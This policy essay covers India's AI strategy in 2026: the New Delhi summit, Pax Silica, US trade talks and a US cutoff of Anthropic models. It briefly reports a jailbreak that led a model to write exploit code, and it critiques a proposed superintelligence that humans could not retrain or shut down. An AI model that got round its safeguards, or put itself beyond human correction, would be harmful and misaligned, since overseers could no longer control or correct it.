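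In a short passage on security, the endorsers agree that it remains important to understand "the potential security aspects" of AI better, and they favour technical solutions, suitable policies and voluntary measures led by industry. The declaration does not mention superintelligence, loss of control, military use or the most capable models. Those models were the summits' original subject, and the Bletchley declaration, which India signed in 2023, warned that they could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". The New Delhi declaration has about 60 more signatories than the Bletchley declaration.

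The speeches could not have changed this. The Council of the EU's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026), a draft that EU officials circulated nine days before the leaders met, differs from the final text only in small corrections and the list of names. Fortune reports that the declaration, expected on Friday, came out late on Saturday. Since the wording was already settled, governments probably spent the extra day working out who would endorse it.

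Investors offered more at the summit than governments did. *The AI Race* (Sharma, 2026), an article in an Indian defence magazine, puts the investment pledged there at about $260 billion, around 200 times the five-year budget of the IndiaAI Mission. Microsoft, Google and the Indian conglomerate Reliance are already building large data centres in India. These will create jobs and bring computing power closer to Indian users, but the American companies will still be subject to American law. Under the US CLOUD Act, for example, the US government can require American cloud companies to hand over data they store in India.

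### How seriously India takes superintelligence

Sundeep Waslekar wrote in his mid-2025 essay *India's AI Gambit* that Indian policymakers and technology leaders "have largely sidestepped the AGI debate". He uses AGI (artificial general intelligence) to mean AI that surpasses human intelligence. He found the caution understandable but thought it "may prove shortsighted". Shortly before the summit, Waslekar, Futehally and Kutty (2026) of the Strategic Foresight Group, a Mumbai think tank, published a longer report under the same title. Pankaj Saran, a former deputy national security adviser, wrote its foreword, so at least some people close to India's security establishment share the concern.

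The longer report is somewhat more favorable to the government. In November 2025 the IT ministry issued AI governance guidelines that list six types of risk, including loss of control and threats to national security as well as more familiar ones such as deepfakes and bias. The guidelines also call for regular checks for new risks, including those from systems that can modify themselves. Waslekar and colleagues conclude that officials are thinking further ahead than most Indian researchers.

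India has not yet built much on those guidelines. The government set up an AI Safety Institute in early 2025, but it has no enforcement powers. It is a network of universities, start-ups and charities that works mainly on problems such as bias and the labelling of AI-made content. According to Waslekar and colleagues, no Indian institution is equipped to study how AI systems might improve themselves or pursue goals their makers did not intend, and parliament has never held a dedicated debate on AI. They acknowledge that the National Security Council may have discussed the subject in private.

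Modi's speeches are weak evidence of what he believes, because a prime minister courting investors has good reason to sound cheerful. The guidelines and the paper-clip example show that the idea of losing control of AI had reached the top of the government. But as of February 2026, there was little public sign that anyone in New Delhi was planning for a loss of control, and even less that anyone was planning for the possibility that another country would gain a decisive lead.

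Indian researchers are often openly dismissive of existential risk. The ethics researcher Sundaraparipurnan Narayanan told Waslekar and colleagues that it would "never be central to India's discourse", because the country's problems are practical, such as biased data, misuse of surveillance and fragile supply chains. Srinivasa Chakravarthy, a neuroscientist at the Indian Institute of Technology (IIT) Madras, pointed out that nuclear weapons once seemed to threaten everyone's existence too: "The threat is still there. But we are still there, too!"

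The interviews cover a small number of experts, many of them from a single institute. They show how people who hold this view reason, but not how common the view is among Indian researchers, let alone among the Indian public or in Brazil, Kenya, Nigeria or Indonesia. A general poll on attitudes to AI would not settle this either, because someone who fears losing a call-centre job and someone who fears a machine beyond human control might both say that AI worries them, yet want quite different things from their government.

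### The case for putting development first

Indian income per head is roughly a thirtieth of America's. Jai Asundi, who runs a policy research centre in Bangalore, doubts that AI will benefit all Indians, because many of them, especially in the countryside, lack proper access to it. A family without a doctor nearby would gain far more from a modest model that reads an X-ray correctly than from a brilliant one it cannot use. India has the world's largest population of young people, as Modi told the summit, and they need work. A frontier laboratory employs thousands of people, while farms, clinics, schools and small firms employ hundreds of millions, so even a small gain in those workers' output would add up to a great deal.

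India also has much less money to spend than its competitors. Waslekar and colleagues estimate that it might have about $20 billion from public and private sources for AI and related technologies over five years. They expect the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia to invest $50 billion to $60 billion each in the second half of the decade, South Korea about $147 billion, China $350 billion and the United States $1 trillion. The Indian figure rests partly on informal conversations, and some of the money is for quantum computing. But even if the true amount is twice as large, India would have only 4 per cent of the American total. Sharma thinks that a country chasing the frontier from two years behind would probably spend billions and remain two years behind. Followers also get some things free. For example, anyone can download DeepSeek's models, and India did not have to pay for the research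 behind them.

The forecasts are also in doubt. Much of the talk of imminent superintelligence comes from companies that need investors to believe in it, and experts' estimates differ by decades. If the 2023 expert survey is right to put the even-odds date at 2047, Indian policymakers have about two decades to consider their response. Many Indian experts doubt that AGI will arrive at all. Some also fear that debates about extreme risk would draw attention away from access, affordability and control of data, which matter to Indians now. Mitesh Khapra, who leads a language-technology centre at IIT Madras, takes a similar view of bias and would start with the many uses where it hardly matters, leaving the harder cases for later.

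Development spending also looks like the safer choice if India's forecast about superintelligence is wrong. If India spent the money on pursuing superintelligence and none arrived, it would have given up clinics and schools for nothing. If it spent the money on development and superintelligence did arrive, it would probably have lost the race anyway, since a few billion dollars more could not have won it.

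Sharma takes this reasoning furthest. He concedes that a superintelligence able to overcome all physical limits overnight would leave most of the world at its mercy, and that "Nothing addresses that future." He therefore plans for futures in which factories and power stations still take years to build, with or without superintelligence. In those futures, he thinks India could become the largest user of robots after China. It would first assemble robots from non-Chinese parts, then gradually replace those parts with its own, as Indian drone makers have done since the government restricted Chinese imports. Large working fleets would produce the data needed to train better robots. India could then trade robots and manufacturing capacity for advanced chips and guaranteed access to the best American models.

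This is a more serious answer to the race than hoping to catch up, because it would give India something to withhold. But it would take time, because drone makers needed years to replace motors and circuit boards one by one, and China already dominates most robot manufacturing. If AI takes over its own research by the early 2030s, India might have a fleet of robots but not yet the factories to build them. A superintelligence might also be very good at designing robots, in which case the country leading the race would need India's for only a few years.

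### Losing a race one does not believe in

A race to superintelligence could harm a country even if its government does not believe the race is happening. Waslekar and colleagues give examples of harm that do not require superintelligence. Terrorists could use an advanced model to design a pathogen, and India has crowded cities, few rural hospitals and a long history of attacks. A foreign government could also restrict access to the most capable models during a crisis, as the US government did five months after their report appeared in January 2026.

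On superintelligence, Waslekar and colleagues quote an Indian business leader who took part in an online discussion in July 2025 as saying that even a 10 per cent chance of AGI by 2030 would be enough reason to prepare. India already applies this reasoning to other threats, keeping a nuclear arsenal against an attack that may never come. They also reject the argument that people have always learned to manage dangerous technologies, citing the accidents at Chernobyl and Fukushima.

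Waslekar and colleagues agree with Sharma that India could do nothing once an uncontrollable superintelligence existed, but they draw the opposite conclusion, that "Prevention is the only cure". Sharma's argument leaves out the years before superintelligence arrives, when governments can still negotiate, vote and decide whom to sell to. The development-first position is persuasive about where India should spend its money, but it gives no reason to stay silent at a summit India is hosting, because diplomacy and a few dozen analysts would cost very little compared with clinics or chips. They want a unit in the National Security Council to follow extreme AI threats, exercises to rehearse for them, and a security report on every AI model that developers build in India or import.

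A development-first official could fairly answer that talk achieves little, since Washington and Beijing might ignore India whatever it said. Waslekar and colleagues reply that India is a huge market and could refuse entry to models that pose even a distant risk of escaping control. But large numbers of Indian users do not bring in much revenue if most of them use free versions, and Indian start-ups build on the same models the government would be blocking, so a ban would hurt India before it hurt the laboratories. India would have a better chance if other governments joined it. Brazil and South Africa have more reason than most to do so because, according to Waslekar and colleagues, they have already included extreme AI risks in draft laws or policies.

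In his earlier essay, Waslekar proposed an agreement for such a group to take to the two superpowers. It would cap the computing used to train any model at 10²⁸ floating-point operations for ten years, with a review after five. It would also create training centres in India, Brazil and South Africa, and an international laboratory for research on health, climate and other sciences. He calls it the reverse of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, because it would restrain a few very ambitious companies, mostly American and Chinese, and leave latecomers free to catch up.

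This proposal addresses India's old objection to discriminatory treaties better than MIRI's draft does, but it would provide much less safety. The proposed cap is 10,000 times higher than MIRI's, and Waslekar expected it to be well above what GPT-5 would need. Laboratories could keep racing under it for some time, especially as algorithms improve. He estimates that the cap is 100,000 times what Indian language models now use, so MIRI's limit would be about ten times what those models use. A cap low enough to stop the leading laboratories would therefore soon stop India too.

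## Pax Silica and the bargain with Washington

India's IT minister signed the Pax Silica Declaration in New Delhi on 20 February 2026, the day after Modi told the summit there that India does not see fear in AI. The declaration aligned India, at least on paper, with the United States, the country most likely to lead the race. Amadori and colleagues treat such a choice as a bet on the patron's goodwill. A government could try to improve its odds by asking for something in return while the patron still needs its help, but the bargain would last only as long as both sides had a reason to keep it.

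### Help now, guarantees later

Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, has proposed such a bargain. It expects American companies to build superintelligence in American data centres, under American jurisdiction, after which the United States might produce about 99 per cent of the world's output. But it thinks China could build superintelligence first, or win the industrial expansion that followed. It therefore argues that middle powers should help the United States stay ahead and, in return, insist on continued access to frontier AI and other new technology, including military technology.

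While AI is speeding up its own development, middle powers would try to keep as much economic and military weight as they could. They would demand frontier models on the same commercial terms as American firms, and comparable access for their armed forces. To make these demands harder to refuse, they would host secure data centres for the AI companies, build the companies' models into their own economies, buy large stakes in the companies once they were listed, and support American foreign policy. The companies would have reason to agree because they would gain customers and a stronger position in disputes with the US government.

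Forethought thinks access alone might keep a country prosperous indefinitely if AI companies capture only a small share of the value their models create, as the makers of general-purpose technologies often have. Most of that value would also have to arise outside the United States, where most of the world's factories, workers and suppliers are.

Middle powers would back these demands with a threat to sell their chips and chipmaking equipment to China instead if Washington refused access and Beijing offered it. Forethought admits that this is far outside what governments would now consider. Later, allies might also demand "kill switches", which would let them destroy American data centres if Washington broke the deal.

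If all this failed, the fallback would be a superintelligence designed to refuse any order to attack other countries or interfere with their sovereignty. The United States could still outgrow everyone else economically, but people elsewhere might be rich too. If world output grew a thousandfold and the United States took 99 per cent of it, the remaining 1 per cent would be ten times what the whole world produces today.

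### Which parts fit India

Forethought has in mind liberal democracies with influence over AI, such as Britain, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. India is a democracy, but it has no chipmaking equipment to withhold. Free Press Journal's *What Is Pax Silica?* (2026) reports that, according to the IT minister, ten semiconductor plants are being set up in India and the first will soon begin commercial production. American AI laboratories do not depend on any of these plants. India also could not buy much influence over an AI company with the roughly $20 billion that Waslekar and colleagues expect it to have.

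The Chinese alternative is also weak. India could hardly entrust its national security to China while the two countries dispute a long border. It can run Chinese open-weight models in hospitals and offices, and the Carnegie Endowment notes growing American concern about India's "deepening technology dependencies" on China. That concern gives India some leverage, but much less than a credible threat to change sides would.

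India cannot shut down data centres on American soil, because its missiles cannot reach the American mainland. It could cut the power to American data centres inside its own borders, but most of the people who lost service would probably be Indian.

India has a large market, many engineers and a position on China's southern flank. ISAS (2026), a Singapore institute that studies South Asia, thinks India's market, engineers and data make it "indispensable" to Washington. Jacob Helberg, the under secretary of state who leads Pax Silica, praises the depth of India's engineering workforce, its mineral refining industry and its work on AI applications in IANS's *US official says India only country to rival China* (2026).

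Engineers may be a poor asset to bargain with, though, if AI takes over software work early. The hope that factory owners will capture the value also suits Japan better than India, which relies more on services. Forethought recommends building factories, robots, solar panels and batteries, and Sharma proposes something similar for India.

Adopting American AI widely is the easiest part of the plan for India to follow, but its benefit is the least certain. Forethought argues that AI companies will not want to cut off a country that uses their products heavily. But such a country would also suffer more from a cut-off than one that had kept alternatives, and an American president might care more about that leverage than about the companies' lost sales.

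### What Washington is trying to win

How much India can ask of the United States depends on what the United States wants from the race. The policy analyst Anton Leicht (2025) argued in *In the Race for AI Supremacy, Can Countries Stay Neutral?* that neither superpower had decided what winning meant. A government that wants military supremacy will guard its best models and treat foreign customers as possible sources of leaks, while one that wants economic supremacy will sell as widely as it can.

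A government can also attach conditions to its sales, using access to draw other countries away from its rival. The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule did this by sorting countries into tiers and letting only close allies, which did not include India, import frontier chips in large numbers. The Trump administration rescinded the rule in May 2025, but Leicht warned in *AI Grand Strategy & The Rest of the World*, a second version of the essay, that no country should be too sure of its place if Washington tried again.

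Whether a country can stay neutral depends on which strategies the US and China choose. If both sell freely, a middle power with something to export can buy from each, and Leicht cites India as an example of this balancing. If both restrict access to their best systems, it has to align with one of them. It would then need to be hard to replace, and to show that it can keep secrets by protecting its data centres well and strictly enforcing export controls.

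The hardest case for middle powers is one in which the United States restricts its best models to protect its lead, while China, unable to close the gap, spreads cheap or open ones to win friends and revenue. A country then has to choose between an expensive place near the frontier and a cheaper arrangement with China. If it chooses China and later needs the restricted models for its security, it may be too late to switch. Leicht expects low-income countries to have particularly little leverage in any of these cases, since AI threatens the digital jobs their workers have been moving into.

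According to Leicht, restriction makes more sense if AI has great military value, if the best models stay well ahead of those anyone can download, and if American-controlled chips remain scarce. Evidence from 2026 suggests that all three conditions hold. Government testers found a wide American lead in cyberattack skills, Chinese models still trail by six to nine months, and Chinese companies still want American chips enough to smuggle them.

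American policy nevertheless mixes export promotion with security restrictions. In July 2025, Trump ordered federal agencies to speed up exports of the "American AI stack", which ISAS describes as everything from chips and servers to models and applications. In remarks published by the Hudson Institute, Helberg defined victory as having the best technology, making American systems the global default, and securing the supply chains. Making American systems the default requires customers like India. But in June 2026, Washington suspended foreign access to two of Anthropic's models, showing that it could put security ahead of sales at very short notice. This has made India's balancing act harder than it was when Leicht wrote.

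Helberg also complained at Hudson that America's opponents use dependency "as a leash". Yet at the Washington event that IANS covered, he warned other countries against an "AI sovereignty" trap, arguing that rebuilding every layer of the technology at home would damage their economies. He is probably right, given how little India can spend. But a country that takes his advice needs some assurance that the United States won't use dependency as a leash too.

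### What Pax Silica commits its members to

Pax Silica began on 12 December 2025 at a Washington summit that India did not attend. Qatar and the UAE signed the declaration in January and India in February. Ten more members joined in June, including Argentina, Chile, Kazakhstan and the European Commission, which signed for the EU. No African country appears among the members named in The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (2026) or the ten newcomers listed in Mint's *India joins US-led pact to safeguard AI supply chains from China* (2026).

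The *Pax Silica Declaration* is short and non-binding. Its signatories support joint work on chips, models, minerals, energy and data networks, and cooperation in protecting sensitive technologies from "undue access, influence, or control". Most important for India, they promise to "endeavor to provide access to trusted partners to the full stack" of AI technology. The declaration does not define a trusted partner or specify quantities, dates or a procedure for complaints. India gave up little in return, since the text does not oblige it to buy anything or to stop trading with China.

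In March 2026 the Carnegie Endowment observed that Washington had attached no licensing requirements to this promise "yet". That was a real improvement for India over the Diffusion Rule, but this administration or a later one could still impose such requirements.

India's foreign ministry gave resilient supply chains, critical minerals, "trusted compute" and innovation as reasons for joining, according to *MEA calls Pax Silica Declaration and India-US AI Opportunity Partnership a milestone* (2026), from the public broadcaster's News On AIR. The IT minister expected the electronics and chip industries to benefit. The Associated Press report carried by Newsday (2026) described a reset in relations with Washington after the quarrel over tariffs and Russian oil. The reset probably best explains the timing, because India signed two weeks after the two governments announced a trade framework.

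They also issued a bilateral addendum, the US-India AI Opportunity Partnership. According to IANS's *US, India bet big on AI, reject fear politics*, the two sides pledged to align their regulatory systems, strengthen chip and energy supply chains, and reject the "paralysis of fear". Helberg later said the addendum had helped shape a declaration that 35 countries signed in June. MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026) summarises that declaration as a commitment to pro-growth policies over strict regulation. If India wanted to bar a dangerous foreign model from its market, as Waslekar and colleagues suggest, Washington could now complain that India was breaking its word.

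The TRUST initiative of February 2025 offers no firmer assurance of access. An Indian Express column describes it as the successor to iCET, an earlier programme on emerging technologies. The column warns that "warmth is not a treaty", even though the TRUST roadmap gives American companies business in India and a reason to lobby on India's behalf.

On 15 November 2026, the United States, India and eight other members signed a more detailed text, the San Francisco Declaration, printed in full in Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026). The signatories agree to work together to safeguard sensitive technologies and critical infrastructure. Sensitive technologies are goods, software, materials and knowledge that would give hostile actors a military advantage or "undue economic leverage", while critical infrastructure includes ports, power supplies and the digital platforms that run them. The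 US State Department proposed five working groups, on regulation, adoption, supply chains, security hubs, and "SI security and resilience". Mint, citing the Financial Times, reports that the members also plan a joint list of technologies to protect from China, which the declaration does not mention.

"SI" stands for super intelligence, but according to a footnote, the term refers to "artificial intelligence" for some unnamed participants. India could therefore sign a document about superintelligence supply chains without taking a view on whether superintelligence is coming.

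The new text is clearer than the old one about what members should protect, but vaguer about what they will receive. It mentions access only in the preamble, where the signatories recognise the importance of "mutually beneficial access to emerging technologies". Hindustan Times' *San Francisco Declaration* says the true test will be whether partners' access to chips, minerals and energy infrastructure changes. The definition of sensitive technologies covers leverage that an enemy might gain over the members, but not leverage that one member might gain over the rest, which is the danger Forethought wants middle powers to insure against.

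### A trade agreement that nobody has signed

The trade talks show how an American promise can fail even when both governments want to keep it. In February 2026 the two governments announced only a framework for an interim trade agreement, though the Indian Express treats the agreement as concluded. In November the White House listed India among the countries with which Trump had "secured" better deals, according to IANS's *White House lists India among trade deals 'secured' by Trump* (2026). But on 3 December India's commerce minister, Piyush Goyal, still hoped to "cross the hump in the near future", as ETV Bharat's *US Largely Puts Tariff Framework In Place, Says Goyal* (2026) reported.

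In return for the 18 per cent American tariff, India would lower its own tariffs on American industrial and farm goods. It also said it intended to buy $500 billion worth of American products over five years. That is $100 billion a year, nearly twice the $52.9 billion of imports from the United States that The New Indian Express' *India-US trade pact and tariffs* (2026) gives for 2025-26. Washington immediately removed a 25 per cent duty it had imposed over India's purchases of Russian oil, citing an Indian commitment to stop them.

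On the day India joined Pax Silica, the US Supreme Court ruled that the emergency law behind Trump's tariffs did not authorise them, which removed the legal basis for the 18 per cent rate. Financial Express' *India-US trade deal* (2026) reports that the administration first replaced it with a temporary 10 per cent surcharge on imports, then in July announced a 10 per cent duty in response to countries' rules on goods made with forced labour. That duty covers about 55 per cent of India's exports to the United States.

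In November American officials proposed a further tariff of up to 25 per cent, this time for alleged excess manufacturing capacity. They would cut it to 17 per cent if India reached an agreement. Hindustan Times' *India continues US trade talks, eyes early 2027 rollout of EU FTA* (2026) reports proposed rates of 18 per cent for Bangladesh and Indonesia and 20 per cent for Vietnam. It also reports that exporters doubt a one-point advantage over Bangladesh and Indonesia is worth much. Even if the tariff applied to all $87.3 billion of India's exports to the United States, one point would be less than $900 million a year.

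Much of the confusion in the press comes from the word "finalised". Goyal used it to describe the deal in October, according to The New Indian Express' *Piyush Goyal says first tranche of India-US trade pact finalised* (2026). Republic World's *India-US Trade Deal Signing Awaits New US Tariff Framework, Says Commerce Secretary* (2026) reports that a month later his commerce secretary said countries could not sign until Washington's new tariff system was in place. Both statements can be true, because negotiators may have agreed on nearly every clause of a deal that is not yet binding. Officials hope to conclude it by 31 March 2027.

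Goyal says India had to redraft the agreement two or three times as American law changed, while its own position stayed the same. India has sensibly held back its tariff cuts until the United States can deliver its side of the agreement. Waiting is harder with AI, because what India wants loses value every month.

ETV Bharat also quotes Goyal as calling the level of the duty "immaterial" as long as India pays less than its competitors. This makes sense for a textile exporter in Gujarat, but it puts Bangladesh, Vietnam and Indonesia at a disadvantage and gives the countries of the Global South one more reason to bargain with Washington separately.

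### Chips for energy and capital

The Gulf states have a more concrete bargain with Washington. They have money and cheap energy, which AI companies need, and they want advanced chips. In May 2025, the UAE and the United States announced plans for a five-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi, and the UAE agreed to finance data centres in America at least as large as those it built at home. That November, the US Commerce Department authorised G42, an Abu Dhabi company, and Humain, a Saudi one, to each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips.

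Export licences like these specify a buyer and a quantity, which the Pax Silica texts do not. The licences also came before Pax Silica, so they were not a reward for membership. India could learn from how the exchange proceeds in stages. The Gulf states invest as the chips arrive, and if Washington stops issuing licences, they can stop investing and keep the chips they have.

The UAE is therefore better placed than India to follow Forethought's advice. It can host data centres and buy shares in AI companies. It also has a more believable alternative to Washington, since the Carnegie Endowment notes that the UAE has engaged with China in developing its AI capacity. But it gave up some of that leverage when G42 agreed to phase out Chinese hardware to satisfy Washington. In a dispute, the US government could also seize the UAE's investments in American data centres.

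### What each side could take back

| Who gives | What it gives | When | What it could withdraw |
|---|---|---|---|
| India, on technology | Closer regulation, protection of supply chains, a market for American AI | Pledges since February 2026, details still to come | Its cooperation and its market, at a high cost to Indian users |
| United States, on technology | An effort to provide chips and models | No date | Closed models within hours, future chips through new licensing rules |
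| India, on trade | Tariff cuts and an intention to buy $500 billion of goods | Mostly after signing | Nearly everything, until it signs |
| United States, on trade | Lower duties than India's rivals pay | After signing, though it has removed the Russian oil duty | Any rate, through a new law or investigation |
| Gulf states | Capital, energy and sites | As construction proceeds | Future investment, and power for campuses at home |
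| United States, to the Gulf | Licensed chips | In batches | Later batches, software support and closed models |

India and the United States have both promised more than they have delivered so far. The technology terms are more lopsided than the others, because Washington could cut off access to a model far faster than India could replace it. But India has not yet handed over anything irreplaceable, so it could still ask for better terms in the working groups.

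### Promises to a country that has already won

A government keeps an inconvenient promise when it would lose more by breaking it. Suppose, using invented figures, that Indian cooperation is worth $50 billion a year to the United States, and withholding the best American AI from India would be worth $20 billion. Washington would keep a promise to share that AI. If AI then replaced most of what Indian engineers do, and cooperation were worth only $10 billion, Washington would gain more by breaking the promise, even if its intentions towards India had not changed. Such a fall in value is realistic because the United States can use AI to find substitutes for nearly everything India offers.

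India's position next to China would lose value too if the United States gained a decisive lead. Washington has courted India for two decades as a counterweight to Beijing, and it would no longer need one. The more India helped the United States win, the sooner it would lose its best claim to a reward. An ally that supplies chip equipment has a similar problem, but it would probably keep its leverage until the United States could make the equipment itself.

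Forethought is more hopeful. It argues that the United States could meet its security needs and become as rich as it liked without attacking anyone, so it would give up little by promising to leave other countries alone. I find this more persuasive about invasion than about access to technology. A dominant United States would have little reason to conquer India, but it could have many small reasons to withhold a new drug or a military system, and the tariff talks suggest that small reasons are often enough for it to withhold something India wants.

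A superintelligence that refused to crush other countries would solve the problem only if the Americans could not retrain it, switch it off, build a stronger one, or bomb the data centres it ran on. Forethought concedes that this means permanently handing military and political power to AI, which Americans might consider insane. As well as checking the training run, foreign inspectors would have to judge whether humans and other AI systems together could still overpower the protected one, which Forethought compares to predicting the winner of a civil war. If the designers had made a mistake in the system's goals, nobody could correct it.

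The other remedies have more ordinary weaknesses. Kill switches require allies that can reach American data centres, and would give Washington a strong reason to harden those data centres. A government can override a company regardless of how its shareholders vote. Leicht and Ball want middle powers to build their futures on imported AI, but they list how to guarantee lasting access among the questions that "have no comfortable answers".

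Neither the Pax Silica Declaration nor the San Francisco Declaration guarantees access, penalises its withdrawal, or limits what a superintelligence may do to other members. The data centres in the Gulf come closest to a remedy in practice, since a host government has some physical control over them.

India could ask for smaller commitments now. Forethought suggests pressing the United States to disclose the rules it gives to powerful AI systems used in government, and to design military AI that complies with international law. India could raise both in the working group on security. It should also want any protection to cover every country, since a clause drafted for Japan and Britain might leave India out. Forethought urges middle powers to start early, because their leverage shrinks as the American lead grows.

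If AI progresses slowly, India would do best to bargain for things that Washington cannot take back, such as chips on Indian soil, factories and models India can download. These would help India through a dispute, but they would not protect it if superintelligence arrived quickly.

In that case a joint pause would serve India better than any promise of access. Forethought also says that middle powers facing total American dominance should first demand a pause or a slowdown, but this is hard to reconcile with the rest of its plan. After years of helping the United States race ahead, its partners would be asking it to stop just as their help was producing results, and they would have less left to offer than when they began.

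## The American cut-off of foreign access in June 2026

In June 2026, less than four months after India joined Pax Silica, the United States barred all foreigners from using an American AI company's two most capable models. The ban showed how Washington might use its control over frontier AI when it is worried, and how little a friendly country could do about it, even though it lasted less than three weeks and did not single out India or demand anything from it.

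Anthropic had released the models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, on 9 June. They are the same model with different safeguards. Fable 5 was for the public and blocked most requests about hacking. Mythos 5 blocked fewer, so Anthropic gave it only to members of Project Glasswing, a programme it had started in April to help selected organisations find and fix flaws in important software before attackers exploit them.

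At 5:21 p.m. Washington time on 12 June, the US government ordered Anthropic to block all foreign nationals, including the company's own foreign employees, from using both models. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone but kept its older models available. It announced the shutdown the same day in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

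### A letter to one company

The order was an "is informed" letter, in which the Commerce Department privately tells a single company that it needs a licence for a certain kind of export. According to Just Security, the department had often sent such letters to companies that sell chips and chipmaking equipment to China. The law firm Greenberg Traurig wrote in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* that it knew of no earlier case in which the United States had used export controls on a particular frontier model.

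In the letter, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick required a licence before any foreign national anywhere could use either model, and threatened criminal and civil penalties. He did not explain why the restrictions were necessary. Bloomberg obtained a copy of the letter, and NewsTimes (2026) carried Bloomberg's report.

The legal basis is doubtful, for reasons set out in Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*. Lutnick cited a rule about military-intelligence users in certain countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela, but applied it to people from every country. He also cited a law that allows temporary controls on emerging technology. Both cover exports, and it is unclear whether a company exports anything when its model answers a question. Under American rules, releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's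 home country (a "deemed export"). But Fable 5's users receive only its answers, not its trained parameters or code. The department wrote in 2016 that potential access to a technology is not a release, and it has treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules.

The department could reply that foreign laboratories could use the answers for distillation, which might amount to a slow transfer of the technology. According to the essay, this argument would probably fail in court, because the rules exempt compiled software from deemed exports even though a patient engineer can reconstruct the source code from it.

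A company called Legion Legaltech sued the US government on 23 June. If it won, Indian users would benefit, but only until Congress passed a clearer law.

Two Democrats and two Republicans in Congress were also uneasy about the order. They sent Lutnick 12 questions in a letter published by Rep. Liccardo's office, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations to the “Claude Mythos 5”* (2026), including whether other public models had the same abilities and whether he had skipped a legally required public notice. In July Jeffrey Kessler, who runs export controls at the Commerce Department, told a House committee that there had been no interagency review because the rules did not require one, S&P Global (2026) reported. The State Department, which leads Pax Silica, therefore had no formal say in an order that affected the citizens of every other Pax Silica member. Even an Indian diplomat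 with excellent contacts there might have had no warning of the ban before it was in the news.

### Why Washington acted

Anthropic thinks the cause was a "jailbreak", a way of getting round a model's safeguards. Its later post, *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), describes a report by Amazon researchers who had prompted Fable 5 to identify several software flaws. In one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic repeated the tasks with other models. Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 found the same flaws, and every model Anthropic tried, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same code.

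If this is right, the ban protected very little, since foreigners could get the same help elsewhere, including from a Chinese model that Washington cannot switch off. But Anthropic ran these tests itself and wanted its product back on sale. The company also reports that the government's testing centre, CAISI, found Fable's safeguards extraordinarily strong before and after it changed them. The Miami Herald cites a person close to Anthropic as saying that the government had tested Fable 5 before its release and approved it.

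*Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) describes a frenzied few days that began when Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, passed the findings to officials. Kessler told Congress that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks of spreading the model. *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* (Hoefer, 2026) mentions a report that a China-linked group had got into Mythos and might copy it, but the report rests on a single source and Anthropic says nobody raised it with the company. Most likely, officials made a hurried decision because of concerns about hacking, perhaps partly driven by fear of China. None of these accounts suggests that India was a target.

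Anthropic accepted that a government should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted it to use a transparent legal process based on technical facts. It also argued that a narrow jailbreak did not justify recalling a product that hundreds of millions of people could use. Since no company can make a model that resists every jailbreak, the same standard would stop nearly all new releases.

### How access came back

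Lutnick eased the controls in two steps. On 26 June he let Anthropic supply Mythos 5 to listed organisations and their foreign employees. Financial Express' *US allows Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 for ‘trusted partners’* reports that the list had more than 100 names. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that in his letter he credited the company with "significant progress" and noted its promise to work with the government on future releases. On 30 June he withdrew the controls on both models, and Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* quotes the announcement.

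Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July with a new filter that blocks the Amazon technique more than 99 per cent of the time. The filter also makes Fable 5 refuse harmless requests from programmers more often.

Foreigners waited longer for Mythos 5. As of 30 June, Anthropic had restored it only for a set of American organisations and was still discussing the foreign members of Glasswing with the government. The next day the company announced that access to both models was back, but did not mention those members. On 13 July India's IT secretary, S. Krishnan, was still negotiating for Mythos with Anthropic and the American authorities, according to IANS's *India Seeks Anthropic's Mythos AI for Cybersecurity Boost* (2026). IANS described American export restrictions as the main hurdle, although Lutnick had formally lifted them two weeks earlier. The government seems to have no longer needed a legal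 ban to influence which foreigners got the model.

Washington's influence may have grown since. Anthropic promised to give American agencies earlier access to models with important security uses, so that the agencies can test them before release. A presidential order of 2 June had already set up a voluntary scheme in which companies share a model with the government up to 30 days before launch and work with officials to choose "trusted partners" for early access. Kessler told Congress that his bureau has tools to limit the spread of a model if a company does not take part. Washington can therefore help decide who gets a new model before other governments know it exists.

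India's access improved in the autumn. The Indian Express' *Centre’s key cybersecurity agency secures access to Anthropic’s Mythos AI model* reports that the Indian Computer Emergency Response Team (CERT-In), a government cybersecurity agency, had Mythos by early November. On 9 November Anthropic released Mythos 5.2 to organisations that pass its checks. Data Ingenious, a software company in Jaipur, announced that it was one of them, though The Tech Portal's *India's Data Ingenious now has access to Anthropic's restricted Mythos 5.2* (2026) notes that the company has not disclosed its level of access or what it has done with the model. On 3 December Anthropic announced an applied AI lab in India. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic to set up India lab to apply AI to citizen services* reports that a small team will start work there in early 2027 on problems such as government portals and rural health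 care. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, Anthropic's head of global affairs, hoped the lab would show what might be possible in sub-Saharan Africa, Latin America and Southeast Asia. India benefits from the access and the lab, but it still depends on the same company and the same government for both.

### What India stood to lose

Indian organisations had joined Glasswing only days before the order. None were among the first members, and Nasscom, the Indian software industry's association, reportedly complained to Anthropic about this, noting that Indian companies maintain code used all over the world. In early June Anthropic admitted about 150 more organisations from over 15 countries, including a few from India that it did not name. Free Press Journal's *Few Indian Entities Get Access To Anthropic's Mythos AI Model* reports that they received Mythos Preview. Lutnick's letter did not mention this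 earlier model, so they may have kept access to it throughout the cut-off.

Few countries were in the programme, so most of the Global South had no Mythos access to lose. A bank in Nairobi or Dhaka could lose access to Fable 5, but it had never had a special defensive tool.

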